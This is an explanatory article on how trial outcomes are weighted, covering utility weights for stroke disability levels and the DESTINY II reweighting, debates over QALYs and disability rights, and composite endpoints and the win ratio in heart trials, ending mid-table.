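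Both methods are too slow to use with every patient in a trial, so most studies use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients grade their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three grades per area, which allows 243 combinations, and the newer one has five, which allows 3,125. A value set, based on a survey of a country's public, converts each combination into a utility weight. *The effect of comorbidity on health-related quality of life for injury patients* gives the example of a 30-year-old man who broke a leg two and a half months earlier. He reported some problems with walking and usual activities, moderate pain, and no problems with self-care or mood. The British value set converts these answers into a weight of 0.69, compared with an average of 0.93 for men of about his age.

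Patients describe their own health, but members of the public judge how good or bad that state of health is. To get a weight for each level of the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), researchers usually average the resulting values for all the patients at that level.

### The 2015 weights

In 2015 Chaisinanunkul and colleagues proposed weights of 1.0, 0.91, 0.76, 0.65, 0.33, 0 and 0 for levels 0 to 6, averaging the results of two earlier studies. In one, people in Britain who had survived a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain completed the EQ-5D, and their answers were scored using time trade-offs made by the British public. In the other, an international panel of doctors and nurses made person trade-offs.

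The two studies produced similar weights, which Chaisinanunkul and colleagues take as a reason to trust the average. The agreement is less reassuring at level 5 because the panel could not rate any state as worse than death. It used a method from the World Health Organization's Global Burden of Disease project, whose disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Chaisinanunkul and colleagues call the resulting measure patient-centred, although the values came from the public and clinicians, and patients only described their health. The researchers acknowledge that weights obtained directly from stroke patients would be desirable.

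They then applied the weights to 11 trials and pooled analyses. Where treatment looked better at every cut-off, the weighted analysis found a significant benefit as often as ordinal analysis did. Hemicraniectomy had the largest effect, raising mean utility from 0.15 to 0.40. Clot removal raised it by 0.10 in the MR CLEAN trial, and the clot-dissolving drug t-PA raised it by 0.09 in its main early trials. In TREVO 2, the newer device increased both independence and deaths. Mean utility was 0.07 higher with it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.18.

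Under these weights, a treatment gets no credit for leaving a patient at level 5 who would otherwise have died. Chaisinanunkul and colleagues argue that this is right for a patient-centred measure, because patients and carers on average do not consider level 5 better than death, and many consider it worse. This differs greatly from ordinal analysis, under which most of surgery's advantage in DESTINY II, the trial of hemicraniectomy in patients over 60, came from patients surviving at level 5 instead of dying.

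If level 5 is scored at zero, the same as death, a treatment could kill every patient who would otherwise have lived at level 5 without changing the average score. Anyone who objects to this must either give level 5 a positive weight or hold that deaths caused by treatment matter in a way that outcome scores cannot capture. An average rating of zero can also hide strong disagreement, for example if half of the people asked rated level 5 at 0.4 and the other half at −0.4.

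### One set of answers, six value sets

More recent data from Japan show how much depends on whose values researchers use. Irie, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-weighted modified rankin scale scores in patients with ischemic stroke*, collected EQ-5D answers from 1,452 patients at seven stroke centres in Fukuoka. They scored the answers with Japan's value set and then scored the same answers with those of five other countries:

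| Level | Japan | Korea | England | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

The value sets differ little on mild disability, with a spread of 0.03 at level 0, but the spread at level 5 is 0.59. Every column uses the same patients' answers, so the patients' health cannot explain any of the difference. Part of it comes from the limits of the value sets. Japan's set cannot give any combination of answers a weight below −0.025, so no patient could have received a score as low as Taiwan's average for level 5.

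Irie and colleagues suggest that Japan's universal health coverage and long-term care insurance may make people there more positive about life with severe disability. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the differences between countries may also reflect how each ran its survey. The weight for level 5 also depended on the version of the questionnaire, falling from 0.28 to 0.17 when the researchers converted the answers to the older three-grade version and used its Japanese value set.

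Studies from elsewhere mostly put level 5 lower than Irie and colleagues do. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of health utility values* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) pooled four studies and got 0.26 for level 4 and −0.04 for level 5. *Patient centered outcomes in stroke* (Delfino, Cavada and colleagues, 2025) followed 773 people in a Chilean community for six months after a first stroke and scored the survivors' answers with Chile's value set, getting −0.10 for level 4 and −0.35 for level 5. Because the patients and the value set were both Chilean, these figures can't show whether life after a stroke is harder in Chile or whether the Chilean public judges the same life more harshly.

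The choice of weights can also change whether a trial shows a significant benefit. In *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale*, Rebchuk, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) applied each of nine published sets of EQ-5D weights to 18 major stroke trials. In 15 trials, the benefit was significant with all nine sets or with none. In the other three, significance depended on the set used. REVASCAT, a trial of clot removal, had a significant benefit with five sets but not with the other four.

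Rebchuk and colleagues observe that sets with higher weights for severe disability were more likely to make a benefit non-significant. This makes sense for treatments that mainly prevent disability, because preventing it gains less if disability is rated as less bad. Higher weights have the opposite effect for a treatment that mainly prevents death. Someone who rates life at levels 4 and 5 more highly should therefore see less benefit in clot removal and more in hemicraniectomy.

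### Reweighting DESTINY II

How large this effect is can be estimated by applying the weights to DESTINY II. Death scores 0 under every value set, and nobody in the trial reached levels 0 to 2, so the result depends only on levels 3, 4 and 5. After six months, surgery had left 4 percentage points more patients at level 3 than intensive care alone, 17 points more at level 4 and 15 points more at level 5. Its gain in mean utility is therefore

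$$\Delta U = 0.04\,s_3 + 0.17\,s_4 + 0.15\,s_5.$$

With Japan's value set this gives

$$0.04 \times 0.62 + 0.17 \times 0.41 + 0.15 \times 0.28 = 0.0248 + 0.0697 + 0.0420 \approx 0.14,$$

and with Taiwan's

$$0.04 \times 0.43 + 0.17 \times (-0.04) + 0.15 \times (-0.31) = 0.0172 - 0.0068 - 0.0465 \approx -0.04.$$

Jüttler and colleagues also published the number of patients at each level after 12 months, which allows the same calculation for the later date:

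| Weights | Gain at 6 months | Gain at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Korea | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| England | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2015 weights | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| China | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| United States | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Taiwan | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Chile (Chilean patients) | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The gain with Japan's values is more than twice the gain with American values, and with Taiwanese or Chilean values surgery does more harm than good. The gain becomes a loss only if levels 4 and 5, taken together, are worse than death. If level 3 is worth 0.6 and levels 4 and 5 are both worth $x$, the gain is $0.024 + 0.32x$, which is positive when $x$ is above −0.075. This break-even weight is only slightly below zero because so few patients reached level 3.

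These figures illustrate how much the weights matter, but they are too rough to settle whether surgeons should operate. The table has no uncertainty intervals, and the trial had only 112 patients. Treating the weights as exact and counting only the play of chance in the trial, a rough 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.21 with Japan's values and −0.10 to 0.03 with Taiwan's. The negative result for Taiwan could therefore easily be due to chance. (Rounding adds a little more error, since the trial's published percentages for intensive care alone add up to 101.)

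The weights also come from different patients, questioned sooner after their stroke. Patients in Fukuoka answered the questionnaire an average of 15 days after their stroke, while the trial's main results are from six months. Irie and colleagues found slightly higher weights among patients who answered after more than two weeks, so weights measured at six months might have been higher. The patients at level 5 in Fukuoka had a median age of 85.5, compared with 70 for all patients in the trial. The Taiwanese column combines the values of the Taiwanese public with the answers of Japanese patients, so it doesn't show how people in Taiwan, let alone German survivors of the operation, feel about their own lives.

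Another problem is that the values differ depending on who answered the questionnaire. When patients in Fukuoka could not respond, someone else, usually a relative, answered for them. With Japan's value set, level 5 averaged 0.42 when patients answered for themselves and 0.24 when others did. The overall average of 0.28 implies that others answered for roughly three quarters of the patients at level 5. Surgery's gain in DESTINY II would be 0.16 using only the patients' own answers and 0.11 using only the answers from others, a larger difference than the one between the Japanese and English value sets. This difference may not be bias, though, because the patients who couldn't answer were probably in worse health than others at the same level.

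### What people consider acceptable

Researchers have also surveyed people more directly about which outcomes they would accept. Neugebauer, Schnabl and colleagues (2016), in *Attitudes of Patients and Relatives Toward Disability and Treatment*, asked patients with mild or moderate strokes, and their relatives, at nine German hospitals which levels of disability would still be acceptable after the kind of massive stroke that hemicraniectomy treats. Thanki, Pressman and colleagues (2024), in *Patients' perceptions on outcomes after mechanical thrombectomy in acute ischemic stroke*, asked American patients, relatives and visitors for the worst level of disability they would accept after treatment for a severe stroke. Olivecrona and Honeybul (2017), in *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome*, surveyed hospital staff after a presentation on the trials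 of hemicraniectomy, much as Honeybul and Ho had done in Australia.

| Respondents | Survey | Would accept level 4 | Would accept level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 German patients | Neugebauer and colleagues | 25% | 7% |
| 199 German relatives | Neugebauer and colleagues | 42% | 16% |
| 164 American patients, relatives and visitors | Thanki and colleagues | 26% | 0% |
| 609 Swedish healthcare workers | Olivecrona and Honeybul | 30% | 4% |
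| 773 Australian healthcare workers | Honeybul and Ho | 9% | 1% |

Most people in every group would not accept level 4, which DESTINY II counted as a success. The table gives little evidence that clinicians as a group have different values from patients, since the Swedish staff answered much like the German patients, while the two groups of healthcare workers differed widely. Honeybul, who led the Australian survey, had often said publicly that level 4 should count as unfavourable. He and Olivecrona concede that this may have influenced the participants there, which would explain part of the gap between the two groups of workers.

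Neugebauer and colleagues conclude that relatives overestimate how much disability patients would accept. But relatives answered the questionnaire about what they would accept for themselves, so the results show only that the two groups have different standards. The difference still matters because relatives usually have to speak for a patient who needs the operation, and those who apply their own standards may agree to an outcome the patient would have rejected.

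Opinions also vary within each group. In *Age dependent attitudes of ischemic patients toward disability*, the worst acceptable level of disability after surgery averaged 3.0 among stroke patients younger than 60 and 2.0 among those over 70. In the older group, it fell to 1.0 if the stroke also affected language. Thanki and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic respondents were more willing to accept disability than white and Asian respondents, but found no association with age or sex. A single set of weights for a whole country averages over these differences.

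An unacceptable outcome is not necessarily worse than death. In *Appraisal of Health States Worse Than Death in Patients with Acute Stroke* (2021), 80 people in hospital with a stroke rated ten possible outcomes. At least half considered these equal to or worse than death:

| Outcome | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Relying on a breathing machine | 66% |
| Relying on a feeding tube | 66% |
| Persistent confusion | 62% |
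| Being unable to communicate | 58% |
| Incontinence | 50% |

A similar survey of 180 seriously ill patients at a Philadelphia hospital had comparable results. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 69% rated incontinence as equal to or worse than death, and 54% said the same about needing constant care. But more than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death. Level 5 combines incontinence with constant care, so these answers are roughly consistent with giving it a weight near or below zero. They are harder to apply to level 4, where someone may use a wheelchair and need help in the bathroom without being incontinent.

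There are good reasons not to take such ratings literally. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, an article from CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher on the Philadelphia survey warns that asking about a single problem makes people focus on it and overlook the rest of their lives. Most of the patients were also imagining problems they didn't have. The review *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* adds that people who call a state worse than death may not mean that someone in it should be allowed to die.

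People's treatment choices also don't match their ratings well. More of the Germans in the survey by Neugebauer and colleagues chose hemicraniectomy than intensive care alone or palliative care, although most would not accept the disability it would probably cause. For strokes on the side of the brain that handles language, respondents who had fully recovered from their own stroke were more likely to choose the operation, even though people without lasting disability were less willing to accept levels 4 and 5. Some who chose the operation may have hoped for an unusually good result, and others may have doubted their own ratings once the alternative was death.

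The reasons people give for their ratings don't correspond closely to mRS levels either. On a SAGE Palliative Medicine podcast (2022), Catherine Auriemma discusses interviews with 29 seriously ill older adults. The most common features of states they considered worse than death were being a burden on loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. Two people at level 5 can differ greatly in both respects.

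### The disability paradox

People who live with a severe disability often rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect they would in the same condition. Researchers call this the disability paradox. In the German survey, patients who were more disabled after their own stroke were more willing to accept levels 4 and 5, which is limited evidence of the paradox. In DESTINY II, most of the survivors and carers who answered said in hindsight that they consented to the treatment.

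The usual explanation is that people adapt to disability in ways that healthy people fail to foresee. They find new activities, lean on relationships and stop comparing each day with their old life. If so, value sets based on the general public give levels 4 and 5 too little weight. In MDedge's *Decompression for malignant stroke in elderly lowers death, disability*, a conference report on DESTINY II, a commentator named Roffe says that the survivors were quite happy, and that people who refuse treatment in a living will might therefore be turning down a life just as happy as the one they had before.

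The trial data don't support such a strong claim. At 12 months, survivors rated their health from 0 to 100. In the surgery group, only 6 of the 22 with a recorded rating put their health above 50, and another 6 put it at 25 or less. These ratings measure health rather than happiness, but Jüttler and colleagues also describe the survivors' quality of life as clearly impaired.

Other evidence suggests that people adapt to disability, but not completely. *A Retrospective Cohort Study to Assess Patient and Physician Reported Outcome Measures*, a study of 21 people who had the operation, cites a large British household survey in which life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and then partly recovered. Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Hemicraniectomy for malignant middle cerebral artery infarction*, found that whether survivors would, in hindsight, have consented to the operation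 depended on how well they had recovered.

Olivecrona and Honeybul's objection would hold even if survivors adapted completely. They argue that doctors need consent before operating, based on what the patient values at that time. Survivors who later approve may have "recalibrated" their expectations, and their approval doesn't entitle a surgeon to override someone who would have refused. On this view, disability should be weighed against death using the person's values before the stroke.

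A reasonable reply to this objection is that informed consent requires understanding the likely result, and someone who wrongly predicts how they would feel at level 4 lacks an important part of that understanding. Olivecrona and Honeybul say that their participants met the standard for informed consent because they had seen the trial results and could ask questions. But knowing that a third of patients end up at level 4 is different from knowing what life at that level is like. Better data could resolve the factual part of this disagreement, such as how well people adapt, but not whether a person's earlier or later values should count when they conflict.

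Even the factual part is hard to study because many of the people whose answers matter most cannot give them. Most survivors in DESTINY II could not adequately answer the question about consent, and only 57% completed a depression questionnaire, mainly because of language loss. Patients who died cannot be asked whether they would have preferred to survive at level 5. In the studies Rebchuk and colleagues reviewed, someone other than the patient answered in a median of 23% of cases, and 13 of the 24 studies did not report how often this happened.

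These gaps could bias the results in either direction. Someone who has lost language may be miserable and unable to say so, or may be more content than relatives assume. Signs of depression are not a reliable substitute for a missing answer, because among the 21 survivors in the retrospective study, depression correlated poorly with whether they found life worth living.

### Disability rights and the law

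Health systems use the same weights to decide which treatments to pay for. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by its utility weight. With the 2015 weights, a drug that adds one year of life produces 0.33 QALYs for a person at level 4 and one QALY for a person with no symptoms. A health system with a fixed maximum price per QALY would therefore pay three times as much for the second person's extra year.

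Disability-rights advocates object that this treats disabled people's lives as worth less. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, urged the government not to use QALYs for this reason. Advocates also object that the weights in value sets mostly reflect the views of people who have never lived with the disabilities they are judging. The disability paradox is evidence for this second objection.

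Defenders of QALYs reply that lower weights for disability also give value to preventing or curing it. If a year at level 4 counted as much as a year at level 0, a treatment that restored someone from level 4 to level 0 would be counted as having no benefit. One compromise, the "equal value of life years gained", counts every added year of life equally and gives separate credit for improvements in quality of life. Applied to survival in DESTINY II, equal weights would make surgery's gain 0.37, almost three times the figure with Japan's values. But using equal weights would also mean overruling patients who believe that life at level 5 would be worse than death.

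The discrimination objection is weaker when the weights compare possible futures for the same kind of patient. Everyone in DESTINY II had been at level 0 or 1 before the stroke, so the weights did not favour one group of patients over another. The objection applies fully when some patients were already disabled. Chaisinanunkul and colleagues recommend their weights partly because the weights would allow trials to include such patients. Yet for someone who was at level 4 before the stroke, returning to that level counts only a third as much as a full recovery to level 0. VJNeurology's *SEED qualitative study* (2026) is an interview with the neurologist Aravind Ganesh about research with patients who already had a disability or dementia. He says that a disability before a stroke doesn't automatically mean a poor quality of life. These patients and their carers mostly wanted to preserve the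 particular hobbies and family activities they still enjoyed.

American law now reflects some of the critics' objections. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare, when it negotiates drug prices, from using research that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A 2024 federal rule prohibits healthcare providers and other organisations that receive federal health funding from using measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life to deny care. A broader ban on QALYs in federal programmes passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but did not become law. These provisions concern coverage, prices and access to care, so researchers can still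 use utility weights as a trial endpoint.

England still relies on QALYs. In December 2025 the British government announced that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for new drugs, would raise its usual limit from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. Researchers published English values for the five-grade EQ-5D in 2018, but NICE declined to adopt them because of concerns about the quality of the underlying data, and continued to use values from a 1993 survey of the British public. Irie and colleagues calculated the English figures for DESTINY II with the 2018 values that NICE did not adopt.

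## How several outcomes are combined into one

Stroke trials can place every patient on one scale, but heart trials usually record separate events, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions, and one patient may have several. To get a single result, investigators often combine these events into a composite endpoint. In the most common form, a patient counts as a failure as soon as any event on the list happens. This counts the different events equally, much as a cut-off on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) counts all levels of disability on the same side of it equally.

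### Why trials pool events

Investigators combine events into one outcome mainly because the worst events have become rarer. *Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* (Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues, 2005) explains that better care has left trials with fewer events to count, so they need more patients and longer follow-up. Including more common events makes a smaller trial possible. The usual justification for combining events assumes that the treatment affects each of them to a similar degree and that patients find them similarly important.

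Neither assumption held in TIME, a trial of 301 people aged 75 or older whose chest pain persisted despite medication. The investigators randomly assigned them either to improved drug treatment or to an examination of the heart's arteries, followed where possible by a procedure to restore blood flow. The composite endpoint was death, non-fatal heart attack or hospital admission for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart). It occurred in 25.5% of the invasive group and 64.2% of the drug group. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates, was 0.31, so the invasive strategy seemed to prevent more than two thirds of the harm.

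The invasive group had five more deaths, six fewer heart attacks and 78 fewer hospital admissions. Almost all the benefit was in avoided admissions, and quality of life after a year was no different. Montori and colleagues imagine a reluctant 76-year-old asking his doctor what he would gain from the procedure, and conclude that the composite outcome is of little use to him in deciding.

One recommendation for judging a combined outcome is to check whether patients find its events similarly important, whether the more and less important events occur about equally often, and whether the treatment probably reduces each by a similar proportion. HOPE, a trial of the drug ramipril, does fairly well on these criteria. Ramipril reduced cardiovascular deaths from 8.1% to 6.1%, heart attacks from 12.3% to 9.9% and strokes from 4.9% to 3.4%. A trial of steroids for chronic lung disease does badly on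 similar importance, because its combined outcome put death and mechanical ventilation in the same class as a doctor's decision to give steroids openly.

The standard analysis, called time to first event, uses only the date of each patient's first event of any kind and ignores whatever happens later. Someone who spends a night in hospital in March and dies in June therefore counts the same as someone who spends that night in hospital and then stays well. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in 5,988 people with heart failure. The trial's main analysis ignored 337 repeat hospital admissions and 148 of the 463 cardiovascular deaths, because those deaths came after a hospital admission.

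Less serious events tend to happen earlier and more often, so they can dominate the combined result. CLEAR tested a cholesterol drug, bempedoic acid, in about 14,000 people. The composite event happened to 819 patients on the drug and 927 on placebo. In the drug group, 94 fewer patients needed a procedure to reopen or bypass a heart artery, 73 fewer had heart attacks and 23 fewer had strokes, but 12 more died of cardiovascular causes. The difference in deaths is small enough that it could be due to chance, but a reader who sees only the composite cannot tell that the drug showed no benefit on the most serious event.

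### The dispute over EXCEL

A composite also depends on how investigators define each event. These definitions were the subject of a bitter public dispute about EXCEL, a trial that compared stents with bypass surgery in 1,905 people with a narrowed left main coronary artery. The composite endpoint was death, stroke or heart attack. After five years it was 2.8 percentage points more common with stents, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 6.5). According to SCAI, a society of cardiologists who perform procedures such as stenting, 13.0% of the stent group and 9.9% of the bypass group had died.

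Both procedures can themselves damage heart muscle, and the damaged muscle releases proteins into the blood. Investigators have to decide how much damage counts as a heart attack. EXCEL's own definition required a large rise in one protein, CK-MB, with the same threshold after either procedure. The main alternative, the Third Universal Definition, accepts smaller rises but requires supporting evidence, such as changes on a heart tracing, and sets different criteria for the two procedures. Gregson, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of Alternative Definitions of Peri-Procedural Myocardial Infarction After Coronary Revascularization*, later applied both definitions to the trial:

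| Definition | Heart attacks caused by stenting | Heart attacks caused by bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL's own | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Universal Definition | 4.0% | 2.2% |

In the EXCEL trial, changing the definition of procedural myocardial infarction turns a 2.4-point advantage for stents into a 1.8-point advantage for surgery. This swing of about four points is larger than the difference between the treatments on the composite outcome. With the Universal Definition, the composite occurred more often after stenting than after surgery at both three and five years, according to Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction*.

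The best-known critic was David Taggart, who chaired the trial's surgical committee and withdrew his name from the five-year paper. In *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, he says that the protocol promised results under both definitions and that publishing only one amounted to changing the definition. He also argues that death should take precedence over everything else, and that the paper gave the difference in deaths too little prominence. Another objection is that the five-year finding of "no significant difference" would not have met the three-year standard. The three-year analysis tested whether stents were worse by less than 4.2 points, and the five-year confidence interval extends to 6.5. The European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery withdrew its support for guidelines that endorsed stents for many of these patients.

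The EXCEL leadership replied that the trial's main definition had never changed. All the investigators, including the surgeons, had agreed on it beforehand because doctors can rarely obtain the supporting evidence after bypass surgery. For example, wounds and painkillers hide chest pain, and bandages interfere with heart tracings. Few hospitals had measured troponin, the preferred protein under the Universal Definition, and the leadership considered it unsound to mix troponin and CK-MB results. Taggart answered that the Universal Definition in force when the protocol was written allowed CK-MB where troponin was unavailable.

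The EXCEL trial's leadership pointed out that death was one of about 35 secondary outcomes and that the trial was too small to settle whether the treatments differed on it. The extra deaths with stents were mostly from cancer and infection years later, which surgery is unlikely to prevent, and a pooled analysis of four trials with 4,394 patients found no difference in mortality. Rates of definite cardiovascular death in EXCEL were also similar, at 5.0% with stents and 4.5% with surgery. Taggart replied that judgments about the cause of death are unreliable and open to bias, whereas death itself is indisputable.

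Gregson and colleagues, who were EXCEL investigators, defend the trial's definition of a heart attack by comparing how well it and the Universal Definition predict later death. A heart attack under the trial's definition was associated with about twice the risk of cardiovascular death, whether surgery or stenting caused it. Under the Universal Definition, the risk was about 12 times higher after surgery but not clearly higher after stenting. The Universal Definition therefore seems to have counted mild damage after stenting but only severe damage after surgery, so using it to compare the two procedures would be unfair to stents.

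This is a good argument for the trial's definition, although the estimate for surgery rests on only 20 heart attacks. The original paper should still have included the other results, because readers needed them to see how much the findings depended on the definition. The argument also doesn't show that a heart attack which doubles the risk of death should count as much as a death. In EXCEL's composite, the extra heart attacks caused by surgery could offset most of the extra deaths in the stent group.

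### How patients and trialists weight the events

Researchers have asked patients directly how bad they consider each event. Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues (2018), in *Are component endpoints equal?*, surveyed 160 people at a Dutch hospital who had just received stents or bypass surgery. The patients saw six sets of four possible outcomes and chose the best and the worst in each set. The researchers then calculated weights from these choices, with death at 1:

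| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stroke causing permanent disability | 1.209 |
| Death within 24 hours | 1.000 |
| Heart attack causing permanent disability | 0.726 |
| Recurrent chest pain | 0.300 |
| Repeat bypass surgery within a year | 0.119 |
| Heart attack with recovery within three months | 0.027 |
| Stroke with recovery within 24 hours | 0.017 |
| Repeat stent procedure within a year | 0.008 |

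About 81% of the patients rejected weighting all events equally. More than half said preventing a disabling stroke was more important than preventing death, although the 36 most educated patients ranked death as the worst outcome. The weights for the two kinds of heart attack differ by a factor of 27, so a composite that counts "heart attacks" may combine events that patients consider very different in importance.

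The weights reflect how often patients picked one outcome over another, so they are a rough guide to how much worse one outcome is than the other. A weight of 1.209 for disabling stroke doesn't mean that patients would accept 12 deaths to prevent 10 disabling strokes. The patients were asked only hours or days after a heart procedure, which may also have affected their answers.

Patients and researchers have different priorities. In an earlier survey that Vaanholt and colleagues cite, 785 American heart patients and 164 authors of heart trials each divided 25 points among five events. Relative to death at 1, the average weights were:

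| Event | Patients | Trial authors |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Stroke | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Procedure to restore blood flow | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Hospital admission for chest pain | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The patients' views also differed widely by age, which the averages don't show. Patients under 45 considered a stroke less than half as bad as death, while those aged 85 or older considered it more than three times as bad as death.

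These weights make it possible to check how much the results of TIME and CLEAR depend on counting every event equally. The table below multiplies each difference in events by its weight and adds up the results. A figure of 10 means that the treatment prevented as much harm, on that weighting, as preventing ten deaths would have done:

| Weights | TIME | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Every event counts as 1 | 79 | 178 |
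| Patients' weights | 24 | 140 |
| Trial authors' weights | 9 | 65 |
| Only deaths count | −5 | −12 |

Both treatments still show a net benefit with either group's weights, but the benefit is much smaller than with equal weights. The drop is especially large in TIME, where the benefit falls by almost 90% with the trial authors' weights. The table also treats small differences in deaths as exact. If the true effect of the invasive strategy in TIME were 15 extra deaths instead of five, drug treatment would be better under the trial authors' weights.

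### The win ratio

One way to give death priority without choosing numerical weights is to rank the events. Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio for this purpose in 2012, and it has become popular in heart trials. It works as follows:

1. Investigators rank the outcomes from most to least important.
2. They pair every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group and compare each pair on the most important outcome.
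3. If one patient did better, the pair is a win or a loss for the treatment and the comparison stops. If neither did, they compare the pair on the next outcome. Pairs that are still equal at the end of the list are ties.
4. They divide the number of wins by the number of losses.

Real trials usually compare how long patients lived, over the period for which both were in the trial. A simpler example uses only whether each event happened. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. In the treatment group, 5 die, 10 survive but go into hospital and 85 have neither event. In the control group, 4 die, 30 survive but go into hospital and 66 have neither event. This makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs:

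| Outcome compared | Wins | Losses | Still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 95 × 4 = 380 | 5 × 96 = 480 | 9,140 |
| Hospital admission | 85 × 30 = 2,550 | 10 × 66 = 660 | 5,930 |
| Total | 2,930 | 1,140 | 5,930 |

The win ratio is

$$\frac{2{,}930}{1{,}140} \approx 2.57.$$

The win ratio clearly favors the treatment even though more of the treated patients died and the investigators ranked death first. On death alone, it would have been 380/480, or 0.79. Ranking death first means only that death decides any pair in which exactly one patient died. Most pairs are tied on death, so admissions decide more than three quarters of the wins and losses, and each of these counts as much as a win or loss on death.

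A rank test in effect gives each outcome a score, and the gap between the scores of two neighbouring outcomes is half the sum of their shares of patients. Across both groups here, 4.5% of patients died, 20% survived with an admission and 75.5% had neither event. The gap is therefore 12.25 points between death and admission and 47.75 points between admission and no event. This makes an admission about 80% as bad as a death (47.75 of the 60 points between no event and death), and few of the people in the surveys would agree with that.

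Preferring the treatment in this example is still reasonable. It prevents 20 admissions and causes one extra death, so it is better if an admission is more than 1/20 as bad as death. But the ratio would also favor the treatment if 18 of its patients had died and the other numbers of events had stayed the same. The treatment would then prevent 20 admissions and cause 14 extra deaths, and the ratio would be 2,488/2,388, or about 1.04. Someone who preferred that treatment would have to consider an admission at least 70% as bad as death.

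Although a ranked list can give death too little weight across the whole trial, it can also give death too much weight within a single pair of patients, because a tiny difference in survival outweighs everything else. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, imagine a trial in which every patient in the treatment group has a severe non-fatal event and no control patient does. The treatment still wins every comparison because the treated patients live slightly longer.

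The win ratio corrects the main fault of time to first event, since it still counts a death that follows an admission. The PARTNER trial compared replacing a heart valve through a catheter against standard care in 358 people too ill for surgery. The conventional analysis left out 61 deaths that followed an admission. The win ratio included them and came to 1.87, with deaths accounting for more than two thirds of the difference between wins and losses. Reporting wins at each step also shows which outcomes a benefit comes from. *Treatment effects in contemporary cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, for example, describes a reanalysis of ADVANCE, a trial in people with diabetes, in which cardiovascular deaths and kidney disease accounted for most of the benefit.

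### Critics and defenders of the win ratio

The win ratio has drawn strong criticism since 2024. Butler, Stockbridge and Packer called it "seductive but potentially misleading" in the title of an article that year. In 2025 Davison, Cotter and Koch conceded its limitations but maintained that ranked outcomes were here to stay. In the same journal issue, Packer and Butler asked in their title whether its use in heart failure trials was "academic desperation or investigator decadence".

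Critics worry most about trials in which minor outcomes near the bottom of the list decide the result. Pocock and colleagues acknowledge the problem. One of their two examples is TRILUMINATE, which tested a repair for a leaking heart valve in 350 people. The treatment group did better on the combined outcome, with a ratio of 1.48, but almost all of its advantage came from a questionnaire about symptoms, and the group did slightly worse on hospital admissions. Patients knew which treatment they had received, which may have influenced their answers.

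The other example, DAPA-MI, tested the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 people after a heart attack. The investigators originally planned to count cardiovascular deaths and admissions for heart failure, but these were too rare. Before learning which treatment each patient was receiving, they replaced the endpoint with a list of seven outcomes that ended with losing at least 5% of body weight. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant, although the original endpoint showed no effect. Weight loss contributed far more to the result than any other outcome. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit, partly because researchers already knew that the drug causes weight loss.

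In *Hierarchical composite endpoints*, Staplin and Judge (2026) raise similar concerns about kidney trials, where a "win" can mean anything from a slightly better laboratory result to much longer survival. They think such a result is impossible to explain to patients. Their main objection is that the method makes trials smaller and shorter, which leaves less evidence about harms. They expect traditional composites to remain the standard for the foreseeable future. Thomsen and colleagues note, however, that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved two drugs for a rare heart disease on the basis of trials that used ranked outcomes.

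Critics also object that the win ratio leaves out ties. Smith, reviewing two critiques on the website JournalFeed, agrees that ignoring ties exaggerates the effect. Pocock and colleagues reply that trials should also report the win difference, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In EMPEROR-Preserved, 75.6% of pairs were ties. The win ratio was 1.25, but the win difference was only 1.9 percentage points. The win difference accounts for ties, but it still counts a win on weight loss as much as a win on death.

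Thomsen and colleagues, who mostly work for drug companies that run such trials, identify deeper problems. One is that win ratios can go round in a circle. Suppose three treatments produce these results, where higher is better:

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
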